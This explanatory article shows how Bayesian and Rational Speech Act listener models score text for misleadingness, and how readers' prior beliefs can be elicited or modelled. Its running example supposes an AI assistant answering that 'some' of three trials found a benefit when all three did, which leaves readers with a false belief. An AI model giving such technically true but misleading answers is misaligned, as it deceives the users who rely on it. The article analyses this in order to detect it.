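# Where a Listener Model's Prior Comes From When Text Is Scored for Misleadingness

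## Why computing what a reader will believe requires a starting belief

A misleading statement leaves its reader believing something false, though the statement itself may be true. Suppose all three trials of a drug found a benefit, and an AI assistant, asked whether the drug works, answers that "some of the three trials found a benefit." That is true, since if all three did, then some did. But a reader may well conclude that at least one trial found no benefit, because a speaker who knew that all three had found a benefit would normally have said "all".

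A true sentence can still mislead, so detecting this requires working out what the reader believes after reading it and comparing those beliefs with the truth. Linguists and cognitive scientists do this with a *listener model*, a formal stand-in for a reader that turns beliefs held before a text into beliefs held after it. The mathematics is short, but the starting beliefs are hard to supply because nobody can read them off the sentence.

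AI developers have a practical reason to care what readers will believe. The constitution that Anthropic released in January 2026, and uses to train its Claude models, forbids Claude from trying to create false impressions, including through "technically true statements" and "misleading implicature". OpenAI reorganised its counterpart, the Model Spec, around five values on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists honesty and transparency as one of them. Anthropic's rule concerns attempts and a listener model computes effects, so a score alone could not show that Claude broke the rule. The effect also depends on the reader, since the same sentence can leave one person with a false belief and another without it.

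### Bayes' rule

A *state* is one of the ways the world might be, among which the listener is uncertain. The drug example has four: zero, one, two or three of the trials found a benefit. The *prior* is the set of probabilities that the listener gives to the states before the text, and the *posterior* is the set after it. Between them stands the *likelihood*, which is how probable the listener thinks the text would be if a given state were true. Bayes' rule connects the three. Writing *s* for a state and *u* for the text (the "utterance"):

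$$P(s \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(u \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies each state's prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. Because the division is the same every time, people who write these models tend to leave it out and use ∝ ("proportional to") instead.

When only one claim is at stake, a second form of the rule is handier. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3. For a claim *H*:

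$$\frac{P(H \mid u)}{P(\text{not } H \mid u)} = \frac{P(u \mid H)}{P(u \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*, the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under the other.

Suppose a town's tap water is safe, and a reader sees a true report that the town has started testing it every day instead of once a month. The reader thinks this report is four times as likely if the water is unsafe as if it is safe. Only this ratio matters, so likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.04 and 0.01. If the reader was undecided, with a prior of 0.5 that the water is unsafe, the prior odds were 1 and the posterior odds are 4. The true report has therefore raised the reader's confidence in a false claim from 0.5 to 0.8.

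The 4 reflects how this reader thinks such reports come about, and the 0.5 is the reader's belief before reading the report. An analyst who knows only the 4 can tell that the report pushes the reader towards the false claim, and by what factor, but not whether the reader ends up believing it, because a reader who started out more sceptical would finish with a lower belief.

### Where the likelihood comes from

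The water example assumed its likelihood ratio. For a sentence like "some of the three trials found a benefit", we can derive one by imagining what a speaker would say in each state. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, likewise describe the likelihood as the output of a speaker the listener imagines. The standard formal version is the Rational Speech Act framework, which grew out of a 2012 model by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, present it as three equations, each building on the previous one.

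At the bottom is the *literal listener*, written L0, which only rules out states in which the sentence is false. Let *T*(*u*, *s*) be 1 if the sentence *u* is true in state *s* and 0 if it is false. Then:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P_{L_0}(s)\cdot T(u,s)$$

The speaker, S1, knows the true state and chooses among the available sentences according to how well each would inform the literal listener:

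$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

Here *C*(*u*) is the cost of the sentence, such as its length, and α is the speaker's rationality. At α = 0 the speaker picks at random among true sentences, and as α grows, the speaker approaches always choosing the best one. At any positive α the speaker never chooses a false sentence, because the literal listener would then give the true state a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. With α = 1 and no costs, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the speaker chooses each sentence in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would give the true state after hearing it.

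The *pragmatic listener*, L1, also asks why the speaker chose this sentence over others. Formally it is Bayes' rule again, with the speaker supplying the likelihood:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) = \frac{P_{S_1}(u \mid s)\,P_{L_1}(s)}{\sum_{s'} P_{S_1}(u \mid s')\,P_{L_1}(s')}$$

The idea behind the equations dates back to at least 1975, when the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners work out what speakers mean by assuming that speakers follow certain maxims of conversation. Scontras and colleagues show that, when the literal listener starts with equal probabilities, the speaker's equation factors into three terms that match three of those maxims: be truthful, be informative, and be brief.

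### The trials example, step by step

In this example, a reader has no idea how the trials went and assigns probability 0.25 to each of the four states. The speaker can say that "none", "some" or "all" of the trials found a benefit. We set α to 1 and costs to zero, and count "some" as literally true whenever at least one trial succeeded.

For the literal listener, "some" rules out only the state with no successes, and the probability of each of the other three rises to 1/3. "All" leaves only the state with three successes, which gets probability 1. If one or two trials succeeded, "some" is the only true sentence available, so the speaker always says it. If all three succeeded, both sentences are true, and the literal listener would give the true state probability 1/3 after hearing "some" and 1 after hearing "all". The speaker chooses between the sentences in proportion to these probabilities,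 and so says "some" with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4 and "all" with probability 3/4.

The pragmatic listener multiplies each prior of 0.25 by these speaker probabilities (0, 1, 1 and 1/4) and rescales.

| Trials that found a benefit | Prior | Literal listener after "some" | Probability that the speaker says "some" | Pragmatic listener after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
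| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The reader's belief in the truth, that all three trials succeeded, falls from 0.25 to 0.11, and belief in the falsehood that at least one failed rises from 0.75 to 0.89. For a literal listener with the same prior, belief in the truth would have risen from 0.25 to 0.33, so whether the assistant's sentence harmed this reader depends on whether the reader reasons about the speaker.

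Whether the sentence misleads also depends on the question. The number of successes the pragmatic reader expects rises slightly, from 1.5 to about 1.67, which is closer to the true figure of 3, because the sentence rules out zero successes. Someone who cares only whether the drug has ever worked in a trial learns something true. The sentence misleads about whether *all* the trials succeeded, which is the belief considered from here on.

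The odds form gives the same answer. The prior odds of "all" are 1/3. The likelihood of "some" is 1/4 if all three succeeded; if not all did, it is the average of 0, 1 and 1 for zero, one and two successes, or 2/3. The likelihood ratio is 3/8, the posterior odds are 1/8, and the probability of "all" is 1/9. But the 2/3 is an average over the reader's own beliefs about zero, one and two successes, so a reader who spread those beliefs differently would have a different likelihood ratio. In the tap water example, the prior and the likelihood ratio were separate numbers, but when a hypothesis combines several states, the ratio depends partly on the prior.

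### How much rests on the other settings

The 0.11 also depends on choices about the speaker. With the even prior kept and α changed, belief in "all" ends at 0.20 for a speaker who picks true sentences at random, about 0.05 for α = 2, and below 0.01 for α = 4. The set of available sentences matters at least as much. If "exactly one" and "exactly two" are added at the original α, the speaker has a more informative sentence than "some" in every state and says "some" a quarter of the time in each of the three states where it is true. The pragmatic reader then ends at 1/3 on "all", the same as the literal reader, so "some" no longer suggests "not all". Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke (2021), in *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals*, make the general point that predictions of this kind depend strongly on the set of alternatives the modeller assumes.

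The equations also assume that the speaker knows the true state. If the reader suspects that the assistant has seen only one of the three trial reports, "some" is the most it could honestly have said, so the reader can infer much less from it. Barnett and colleagues describe a related case, faint praise, where "James has very good handwriting" counts against James only if the person praising him could be expected to know something better about him.

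Some people do reason about speakers in this way. Barnett and colleagues had people play the Stick Contest, in which a judge decides whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, is above or below 5 inches. A contestant who can see all five may reveal one. Some contestants earn a reward if the judge decides "above", and others if the judge decides "below". A 6-inch stick is weak evidence for "above", so taken at face value it should move the judge slightly that way. Before anyone judged, the researchers asked each participant which stick a contestant would show first. Of the 723 people who completed the task, 485 expected the strongest one. Weak evidence moved their beliefs away from the side it supported, to an average rating of 34.7 on a slider where a rating near 50 meant no movement. The other 238 averaged 50.1.

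So true evidence can lower belief in the claim it supports, and roughly two thirds of these participants behaved like pragmatic listeners. This is decent support for the mechanism, but not for the particular numbers in the trials example. The contestants wanted to win and the judges knew it, so the researchers' model includes an extra term for the speaker's wish to persuade. The speaker in the trials example wants only to inform.

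### No neutral starting point

Even when all the speaker's settings are fixed, the listener's conclusion still depends on the prior, which alone can change which reading is most probable. Scontras and colleagues use an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, where a speaker has one word with which to pick out an object. A pragmatic listener who starts with equal probabilities hears "blue" and assigns 0.6 to the blue square, because a speaker who meant the circle would more likely have said "circle". The likelihood of "blue" is 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the circle, so the circle becomes the more probable reading if the listener already thought it more than one and a half times as probable as the blue square. The word still shifts the listener's belief toward the square, but not enough to outweigh the prior. Similarly, a reader nearly certain that the drug succeeded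 in every trial could notice the assistant's "some", lose a little confidence and still believe the truth.

Modellers usually assume equal starting probabilities. That is reasonable in a game with three coloured shapes, where nobody has grounds to expect one over another. But someone asking about a drug may already have evidence about whether it works, such as a doctor's recommendation or a cousin who took it and felt nothing.

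Assigning equal probabilities is also a choice of prior, because the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. Two readers could both claim to have no opinion about the results of three trials and still start with different beliefs. A reader who spreads belief evenly over the four possible *counts* of successes gives "all three succeeded" a probability of 1/4, while one who spreads it evenly over the eight possible *patterns* of success and failure (such as the first trial succeeding and the others failing) gives it 1/8.

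Both the literal listener and the pragmatic listener in the model have a prior. Scontras and colleagues keep the literal listener's prior flat by default. The trials example follows them, so the speaker's 1/4 stays the same whatever a given reader believes. Grusdt and colleagues use a single prior for both listeners, so a change in the reader's beliefs also changes what the reader expects the speaker to say.

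There are four obvious ways to get the pragmatic listener's prior. The first is to ask people what they believe before they see the text. The second is to average many people's answers and treat the result as a typical reader's beliefs. The third is to prompt a language model to estimate how probable each state is, either from its own perspective or from that of a person it imitates. The fourth is to infer a single user's beliefs from what that user has written before. This last method comes closest to modeling the person who will read the sentence, but it has the least data to work with.

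## Measuring people's prior beliefs by asking them

To ask people for their prior in the drug example, a researcher could tell them that a drug went through three trials and ask how many they think found a benefit. An answer of "two" isn't enough, because the listener model requires a probability for each of the four states. Most people have never expressed a belief in that form. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a person to reveal their probabilities. The procedures differ mainly in how much they rely on the person, rather than the researcher, to turn beliefs into probabilities.

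### Sliders, single numbers and comparisons

The *binned histogram* measures a participant's whole distribution at once. *What does the crowd believe?* (Franke, Dablander and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that several builders of listener models have used. A participant reads that someone bought a watch and sees 15 sliders, one for each price range, the last being "more than $750". Each slider runs from "impossible" to "extremely likely", and its position is recorded as a number between 0 and 1. Dividing each number by the sum of all 15 gives that participant's distribution. Averaging these distributions over participants gives a *pooled prior* for the whole group.

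The drug example needs only four sliders. Suppose a participant sets them at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for zero, one, two and three successes. Dividing each position by their sum, 2, gives a prior of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If a pragmatic listener with this prior reads that "some of the three trials found a benefit", their belief that all three did falls from 0.4 to 0.17. Sliders set half as high would give the same prior, because dividing by the sum keeps only the proportions. Franke and colleagues accept this because they assume that people use the sliders to show relative, not absolute, likelihood.

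A *give-a-number* task asks for a single estimate, such as the price of a watch. It is quick and easy to understand, but one number gives little information about how sure the person is. Researchers can pool many people's answers and treat the frequencies as a distribution, but this may not match what each person believes. Suppose everyone assigned probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the values zero, one, two and three, and answered with the most probable value. Everyone would say "three", and the pooled distribution would give it a probability of 1 instead of 0.4. When people answer this way, the spread of their answers reflects how much they disagree with one another rather than how uncertain each of them is. Researchers can instead assume that beliefs follow a particular family of curves and find the curve that best explains the answers, but the result then depends on the assumed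 shape.

In a *paired comparison*, the participant sees two possibilities side by side, such as a watch at $50 and a watch at $250, and clicks the one they think is more likely. The computer records only the choice. With enough choices, researchers can rank the possibilities, but turning the ranking into probabilities requires an assumption about how people choose.

### Do the three tasks agree?

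If all three tasks measure the same beliefs, their results should be consistent. Franke and colleagues tested this with 20 self-reported native English speakers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The eight everyday items were the temperature of a coffee from a vending machine, the length of a commute, how many of 14 children laughed at a joke, the price of a laptop, how many of 14 marbles sank in a pool, the length of a blockbuster film, weekly hours of television, and the price of a watch. They divided each item's possible values into 15 bins. For every item, each participant set 15 sliders, gave one number and made five comparisons.

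To combine the answers, the researchers built a hierarchical model, which estimates individual beliefs and a population belief at the same time. Item *j* has a population belief *Q*, a set of 15 probabilities, and participant *i* has a personal version *P* that scatters around it:

$$P_{ij} \sim \text{Dirichlet}(w\,Q_j)$$

A Dirichlet distribution generates random sets of probabilities that add up to 1, and *w* controls how closely they cluster around *Q*. The estimate of *w* from the data is about 15.6. At that value, individual probabilities for a bin with a population probability of 0.2 have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so people differed a good deal.

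Three formulas then connect each person's *P* to that person's answers. A slider position is the bin's probability plus noise. The chance of naming a number in bin *k* is proportional to exp(*a*·*P_k*), where a larger *a* means a stronger tendency to name the most probable value. At the estimated *a* of about 27, a person is roughly 15 times as likely to name a number in a bin with probability 0.2 as in one with probability 0.1. Someone who drew answers at random from their own beliefs would be only twice as likely. For the comparisons, the model assumes that people choose whichever bin is closer to the one they think most probable.

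The averaged, normalised slider ratings were close to the inferred population belief on all eight items, and Franke and colleagues conclude that they are a practical way to approximate what a group believes. This support is useful but limited, because the study had no independent record of what participants believed, and the model inferred the population belief largely from the same sliders. The study collected 2,400 slider positions, but only 160 numbers and 800 comparisons. The result therefore shows that a simple average does about as well as an elaborate model of the same data, and that the other two tasks are mostly consistent with that average.

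The model did not fit some answers. More than 40% of participants guessed that the coffee was about 150°F, more than the sliders would predict for this round number. On the sliders, participants rated one, five and ten sinking marbles about equally probable, yet in direct comparisons nearly everyone chose five over one and ten over five. The researchers suspect that people pictured the likeliest outcome, all 14 sinking, and clicked the number nearer to it, so they included that rule in the model. But the same rule predicts that nearly everyone would choose one sinking marble over none, which did not happen. Perhaps people who imagine a marble floating conclude that these are strange marbles and that all 14 will float, as Judith Degen, Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman suggested in 2015.

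### Testing the questions against a known answer

When people's true beliefs are unknown, the best available check is whether different tasks give similar answers. Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021), in *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys*, avoided this problem by creating the belief themselves. They showed about 3,600 people on Mechanical Turk an invented party's results in 100 invented local elections, each for about half a second, and then asked what vote share the party would get in similar districts. They had drawn the results from a known distribution, which they could compare with people's answers. This assumes that participants had no earlier opinion about the party and took in what they saw.

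Each participant answered questions in one of five formats. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the answers and measured how far it was from the true distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. The table includes only the roughly 60% of participants who passed both attention checks. The group error is a sum over four versions of the experiment, which used narrow or wide and symmetric or skewed distributions. The individual error is a median over people, so errors can be compared only within a column.

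| Format | What the participant supplies | Group error | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski question | Most likely value, a lower and an upper bound, and the chance of falling outside each | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Quantile question | The median and the two quartiles, with a chance to correct them | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Bins and balls | 100 balls placed in bins on the screen | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Wide interval | Most likely value, and the chances of a result below 40% and above 60% | 1.31 | 0.92 |
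| Narrow interval | The same, with limits of 45% and 55% | 1.48 | 0.93 |

The format that did best is named after the economist Charles Manski. It may have done best because people choose their own bounds before they attach probabilities to them. Bins and balls, the format most similar to the slider histogram, was much more accurate for individuals than for the group. Most of its errors came from skewed distributions. In one, the true average vote share was 66.7%. The Manski question gave 66.6%, while bins and balls gave about 60%, an estimate pulled towards the middle.

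The question format also matters when nobody knows the right answer. In another survey, Leemann and colleagues asked 500 people what share of the popular vote Donald Trump would win in November 2020. The group belief had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points when measured with the Manski question and 17.9 when measured with the wide interval question. A listener model would treat readers with the wider belief as far easier to persuade, although the two groups differed only in which questions they happened to get.

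The Manski question may not suit the drug example. Leemann and colleagues assumed that beliefs have a single peak, but a reader who thinks a drug either always works or never works has a belief with two peaks. Four sliders can capture that belief directly.

### Paying for honest answers

Some errors may come from carelessness, or from participants who say what sounds good. Economists try to prevent both with money. A *scoring rule* pays according to the stated probability and what turns out to be true. Under the quadratic rule, someone who reports probability *r* for a claim earns 1 − (1 − *r*)² if it is true and 1 − *r*² if it is false. A person whose real belief is *p* can then expect to earn:

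$$1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *r* equals *p*, so an honest report earns the most on average. With a real belief of 0.7, an honest report earns an average of 0.79, a report of 0.5 earns 0.75 and a report of 1 earns 0.70. But a report of 0.5 earns 0.75 whether the claim is true or false, and a person who dislikes risk may prefer that certainty. The *binarised* scoring rule deals with this by turning the score into the chance of winning a fixed prize, so no report guarantees a payment.

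A bet can also measure a person's probability. The researcher offers a choice between a prize if all three trials found a benefit and the same prize with a stated chance, say 60%, and varies the chance until the person has no preference. That chance is the person's probability that all three trials found a benefit. Bets and scoring rules both require someone to establish the truth so that the researcher can pay out, but scoring misleadingness requires that anyway.

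It is less clear how much payment helps. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a blog summary of one comparison, says that simply asking people online may be cheaper than the more complicated schemes and at least as accurate. One reason may be that, under the quadratic formula, reporting 0.6 instead of an honest 0.7 lowers the expected payment by only a hundredth of the maximum, which gives people little reason to think harder.

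### The layout of the question

Paying people also fails to remove a bias that comes from the form of the question. In the working paper *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) asked 101 people in a laboratory to estimate the chance that they had come first in a randomly chosen group of four. Those who saw two options, first or not first, gave an average of 38%. Those who had to spread 100% over all four ranks gave first place 22%. Both groups earned money under the same rule, and only for the estimate about first place. Taken at face value, the first group was overconfident and the second was not.

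Zihlmann's explanation is that a report mixes the person's real belief *p* with a default *d*, the share that each option would get if all options were equally probable:

$$\text{report} = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,d$$

The default is 0.5 with two options and 0.25 with four. The weight α is estimated by comparing the two layouts, and for this question it was 0.64. With the default removed, the average belief is about 15.5%, close to the roughly 16% of participants who named first place when asked for their most likely rank. In a task about guessing which urn a ball came from, α was only 0.26. A similar shift appeared outside the laboratory, among 415 people in a betting pool for the 2022 World Cup. Their average for "Serbia wins or draws" against Switzerland was 40% when it was a single option and 53% in total when the two outcomes were listed separately.

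This may also explain part of the pull in the bins-and-balls question. The bins ran from 25% to 85%, so an even spread across them would centre on 55%, below the true 66.7%.

In the drug example, take a reader who is 80% sure that all three trials succeeded and divides the rest evenly among the other outcomes. After reading "some", this reader's belief in the truth, that all three succeeded, should be 0.60. If α is 0.26, the reader's answers on four sliders would give a prior of 0.66 instead of 0.80, and the listener model's final belief would be 0.42. The calculation would wrongly show that the reader doubts the truth. Asking the reader to choose between "all three" and "not all three" would give a prior of 0.72 and a final belief of 0.49.

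Zihlmann proposes to ask every question in two layouts, estimate α from the gap between the answers, and subtract the default's effect. In the urn task, where the laws of probability fix the right answer, the corrected belief was at least as close to that answer as the raw report in about 80% of cases. But the average error fell significantly only after Zihlmann excluded answers that looked like simple mistakes. The correction also applies the same α to everyone, so it suits group averages better than individual readers. And since α ranged from 0.26 to 0.64 within a single paper, a researcher cannot reuse an estimate from another study.

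### Letting each answer set the next question

*Iterated learning* estimates a person's prior from a chain of their answers, without asking for probabilities. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, asked questions such as how old a 39-year-old man will be when he dies. If a participant answered 75, the computer picked a random age up to 75, say 31, and later asked about a man of that age. The new answer set the range for the next question, and so on. The researchers discarded the early answers and treated the rest as draws from the participant's prior.

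The drug trials show why this works. The researcher tells a person the result of one trial, picked at random, and asks how many of the three trials found a benefit. If the person says "two", the computer takes three trials with two successes and reports one of them at random, so the next report is a success with probability 2/3. If the person's prior gives zero, one, two and three successes a probability of 1/4 each, then by Bayes' rule, after hearing of a success, they should give one, two and three successes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. After a failure, they should give zero, one and two successes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the person picks answers at random with these probabilities, half the reports are successes in the long run. Averaging the two cases then gives each of the four answers a probability of 1/4, which is the prior.

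The general argument has the same form. Call the person's answer *h* and the information they receive *d*. Averaging the posterior over the information that the prior itself would generate gives back the prior:

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)$$

So once the answers follow the prior, they go on following it, and under mild conditions the chain gets there from any starting point.

This depends on people answering in proportion to their beliefs. If the person in the example always gave the most probable answer, they would answer "three" after one report of a success. The computer could then report only successes, and the person would keep answering "three", despite a prior of 1/4.

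Lewandowsky and colleagues ran eight such chains of 20 questions with each of 35 people, mixing all 160 questions together. The chains covered quantities such as film takings, the reigns of pharaohs and baking times for cakes, and they started from five different values. After one to four questions, the starting value had no detectable effect on the answers. For the six quantities whose real distribution they knew, the researchers also simulated a Bayesian who answered the same questions using that distribution as the prior. The simulated answers closely matched people's, with an r² (the share of variation explained) between 0.79 for film lengths and 0.99 for film takings and pharaohs.

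That is good evidence that people have detailed knowledge of everyday quantities and that the chains can bring it out. It does not settle the assumption about random answering because, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can observe a prior separately from the way a person turns it into answers. The strong tendency to name the most probable value in Franke and colleagues' data is evidence against the assumption, although that task asked each person only once per item. Chains also work best within one person. When a chain passes between people with different priors, it can settle on a distribution that matches neither any one person's prior nor the average of their priors. A language model can take the person's place, and it can be asked the same question 20 times without fatigue.

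### Asking before and after, or asking someone else

To measure how a sentence changes readers' beliefs, a researcher needs to know what they believed before and after reading it. Asking the same people both times gives each participant their own prior, so the researcher can check whether the listener model predicts how that person's beliefs change. But asking first may change how people read. Someone who has just set sliders for zero, one, two and three successes has thought about the possibility that only some trials worked, and may notice the assistant's "some" where an ordinary reader would pass over it. Participants may also repeat their first answer to seem consistent, or change it because they assume the researcher wants a change.

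The layout bias affects this design too. If the question looks the same both times and α stays the same, subtracting one answer from the other cancels the default, but the measured change in belief is smaller than the real one. With α at 0.26, a real fall of 0.20 would appear as about 0.15.

Researchers can instead put the question to a separate control group that doesn't see the text. If they assign people at random, the control group's average stands in for the beliefs that readers would have reported before reading, and readers don't get a hint from being asked first. Franke and colleagues give this as a reason to want good population-level priors, so that one set of participants can supply the prior and another can do the task. They do not measure how much asking first affects people's answers.

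A control group doesn't give the researcher a prior for any individual reader. Its average could be 0.5 because everyone is undecided, or because half the people are nearly sure of the truth and half are nearly sure of the falsehood, and the same sentence can affect these two groups very differently. A study can combine the designs by asking a random half of the readers beforehand and everyone afterwards. If the two halves end up with similar beliefs, asking first probably had little effect, and the individual priors are usable. This takes more participants, and the check has to be repeated when the topic changes, since people may infer more from a question about an unfamiliar drug than from one about the price of a watch.

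### What elicitation cannot reach

All of these procedures require the researcher to decide in advance what the belief is about. Sliders need bins, and even iterated learning needs a quantity to ask about. The four states in the drug example cannot represent the belief of a reader who suspects that the company ran a fourth trial and hid it. An extra slider for "something else" would record the suspicion, but the listener model could not use it, because it would have no likelihood for the sentence in a state that nobody has described. A slider for the fourth trial would suggest the idea to participants who had never thought of it, and would change the default for all the other options.

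The number of states also grows quickly. A reader may be unsure whether the assistant has seen all three reports, and may also care about side effects. Four possible numbers of successes, two possibilities for what the assistant knows and three levels of side effects make 24 combinations. Franke and colleagues leave open whether their sliders would work for beliefs about several things at once, or for qualities such as intelligence that have no familiar unit for labeling the bins.

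Each measurement covers one question at one time. The 2,400 slider positions in Franke and colleagues' study give priors for eight items, and none of them helps with questions about a drug, a tax rule or a neighbour's planning application. An AI assistant may be asked about all three, and scoring its answers would require priors that nobody has measured yet.

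## Whether listeners use the prior that was measured

Even if a researcher measured exactly what a reader believed before the text, the reader might not interpret the text using that belief. The listener model assumes the belief stays unchanged, but an odd sentence can make a reader doubt that the usual expectations apply. For example, nearly everyone expects marbles to sink, but someone who hears that "some of the marbles sank" may wonder whether these marbles are hollow plastic or whether thick algae covers the water.

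### Some of the marbles sank

Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015), in *Wonky worlds*, measured how strongly people's expectations shape their reading of such sentences. To get the priors, they asked 60 people on Mechanical Turk about events involving 15 objects, such as John throwing 15 marbles into a pool. Participants moved a slider from 0 to 15 to show how many of the objects they thought had sunk, broken or stuck to the wall, depending on the event. Each person judged a random 30 of the 90 items. The researchers smoothed the 12 to 29 answers for each item into a pooled prior over the numbers 0 to 15.

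Two new groups of 120 people then read the same descriptions, followed by the remark "Some of the marbles sank" from someone who had watched. One group estimated how many marbles sank. The other rated how likely it was that none, up to half, more than half or all of them had sunk.

The standard pragmatic listener model, in which the speaker shares the listener's prior, makes two predictions. If the listener was nearly certain that all 15 marbles would sink, they should still be nearly certain after hearing the sentence, and should not infer "not all". For objects that are more likely than not to sink, the sentence should barely change the number the listener expects. "Some" rules out only zero, and the speaker's choice not to say "all" is evidence only against 15, so the numbers from 1 to 14 keep their relative probabilities.

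Neither prediction held. Participants gave a low probability to "all" after hearing "some", even for events like sinking marbles. Their estimates did rise with the prior, but the slope was only 0.18 for the number of objects and 0.06 for the probability of "all". A slope of 1 would mean that answers rose one for one with the prior. Participants still used world knowledge when the remark left the number open, as "Typical" and "What a stupid thing to do" did, and their answers then closely tracked the prior.

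The way the prior was measured may explain part of the gap, because a prior pooled from single guesses can be more extreme than the beliefs of the people who made them. But with the speaker settings from the trials example, a listener only 70% sure that all 15 marbles would sink should still end up giving "all" a probability of about 0.49. Participants' ratings were generally low, which suggests that measurement error doesn't explain the whole gap.

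### Falling back on an even prior

Degen and colleagues proposed that the listener is unsure whether the situation is normal. They added a variable *w*, for "wonky", which selects between two priors:

$$P(s \mid w) \propto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the situation is abnormal} \\ P_{\text{usual}}(s) & \text{if it is normal} \end{cases}$$

In an abnormal situation the listener abandons the measured prior and treats every number as equally probable. The speaker and the literal listener both take the kind of situation as given, and only the pragmatic listener has to work it out, together with the state:

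$$P_{L_1}(s, w \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s, w)\,P(s \mid w)\,P(w)$$

If a sentence is hard to explain under the usual prior, the listener assigns a higher probability to abnormality and gives the even prior more weight in its conclusion.

The researchers set the starting probability of abnormality to 0.5 and the speaker's rationality to 2 to fit the participants' answers. The mean squared error for the expected number fell from 14.53 in the standard model to 2.15, so the typical error shrank from about 3.8 objects to about 1.5. For the probability of "all", the error fell from 0.07 to 0.01. Adding an adjustable number improves almost any model's fit to the data used to set it, but seldom by this much.

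A further experiment tested the idea more fairly, because the model was not adjusted again before its predictions were compared with new ratings. Another 60 people read the same scenarios and remarks and rated how likely it was that the objects were normal. After "some", people found the objects strange when the event had been very improbable, fairly normal when it had been moderately probable, and stranger again when it had been almost certain. The model predicts this lopsided U shape, but it captured the pattern much better than the individual values. On a scale from 0 to 1, its mean squared error was 0.07, a typical miss of about 0.26.

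It is unclear what the listeners revise. They were asked about the objects, but Degen and colleagues acknowledge that people might instead change their minds about the event, the speaker's beliefs or how the speaker uses words. The researchers also chose the even fallback prior for simplicity. A listener could also adjust the usual prior slightly, or switch to a different extreme belief that would make the sentence sensible.

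### An optimistic reader of the trials

These choices affect a misleadingness score. For example, a reader who has heard good things about the drug might have a measured prior of 0.01, 0.02, 0.07 and 0.90 for zero, one, two and three successes. The results, the assistant's sentence and the speaker's settings are the same as in the original example.

In the first case, the speaker and reader share this prior. After "some", the literal listener would give "all three" a probability of 0.90/0.99, or 0.91, so a speaker who knows that all three succeeded says "some" with probability 0.91/1.91, or 0.48. The reader weighs 0.90 × 0.48, or 0.43, for three successes against 0.09 for one or two, and so ends up giving the truth, that all three succeeded, a probability of 0.83.

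If the same reader gives a starting probability of 0.5 to the situation being abnormal, the normal case contributes the same weights as before, 0.43 for "all three" and 0.09 for one or two successes. In the abnormal case, every state starts at 0.25, and a speaker who knows that all three trials succeeded says "some" a quarter of the time, so the weights are 0.06 for "all three" and 0.50 for one or two. Since both cases are equally probable at the start, the weights can be added, and "all three" receives 0.49 out of 1.08, or 0.45.

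Belief in the falsehood that at least one trial failed is therefore 0.17 in one calculation and 0.55 in the other. Under a *threshold verdict*, a text counts as misleading if belief in a falsehood ends above a fixed level, here 0.5, so the verdict changes from "not misleading" to "misleading" even though the reader's slider answers are the same in both cases.

The oddness of the sentence contributes little to this change. An optimistic reader would expect to hear "some" with probability 0.52 if the situation is normal and 0.56 if it is abnormal, so hearing it raises the probability of abnormality only from 0.50 to 0.52. Nearly all of the fall from 0.83 to 0.45 comes from the reader's prior of 0.5 on abnormality. Any prior above about 0.44 produces a verdict of "misleading".

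The result also depends on which outcomes the fallback treats as equally likely. With the 0.5 kept, spreading the fallback evenly over the eight patterns of success and failure, instead of the four counts, leaves belief in "all three" at 0.35. If the fallback gives half its probability to "all three" and divides the rest evenly among the other counts, belief ends at 0.59, and the sentence no longer counts as misleading. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, make the same point about the marbles. Given that some marbles sank, an even prior gives "all" a probability of 1/15 if the question is how many sank, 1/2 if it is whether all sank, and almost 0 if it is which ones sank.

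### Whose prior changes?

Cremers and colleagues also object to how the fallback model uses the measured prior. Before reading any sentence, the optimistic reader in that model gives "all three" a probability of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575, although the reader reported 0.90. The equations apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they start from 0.575 instead of the prior the researcher measured.

One defence is that people using the sliders don't think of abnormal situations until an odd sentence brings them to mind. Cremers and colleagues find this implausible when the overlooked possibility has a probability as high as 0.5. They suggest that the fitted number could instead measure how far people abandon their background knowledge when they interpret a sentence. This would resemble base-rate neglect, so the model would be describing a departure from Bayesian reasoning. Daniel Kahneman and Amos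 Tversky described base-rate neglect in 1973 as the tendency to ignore general frequencies when judging a particular case.

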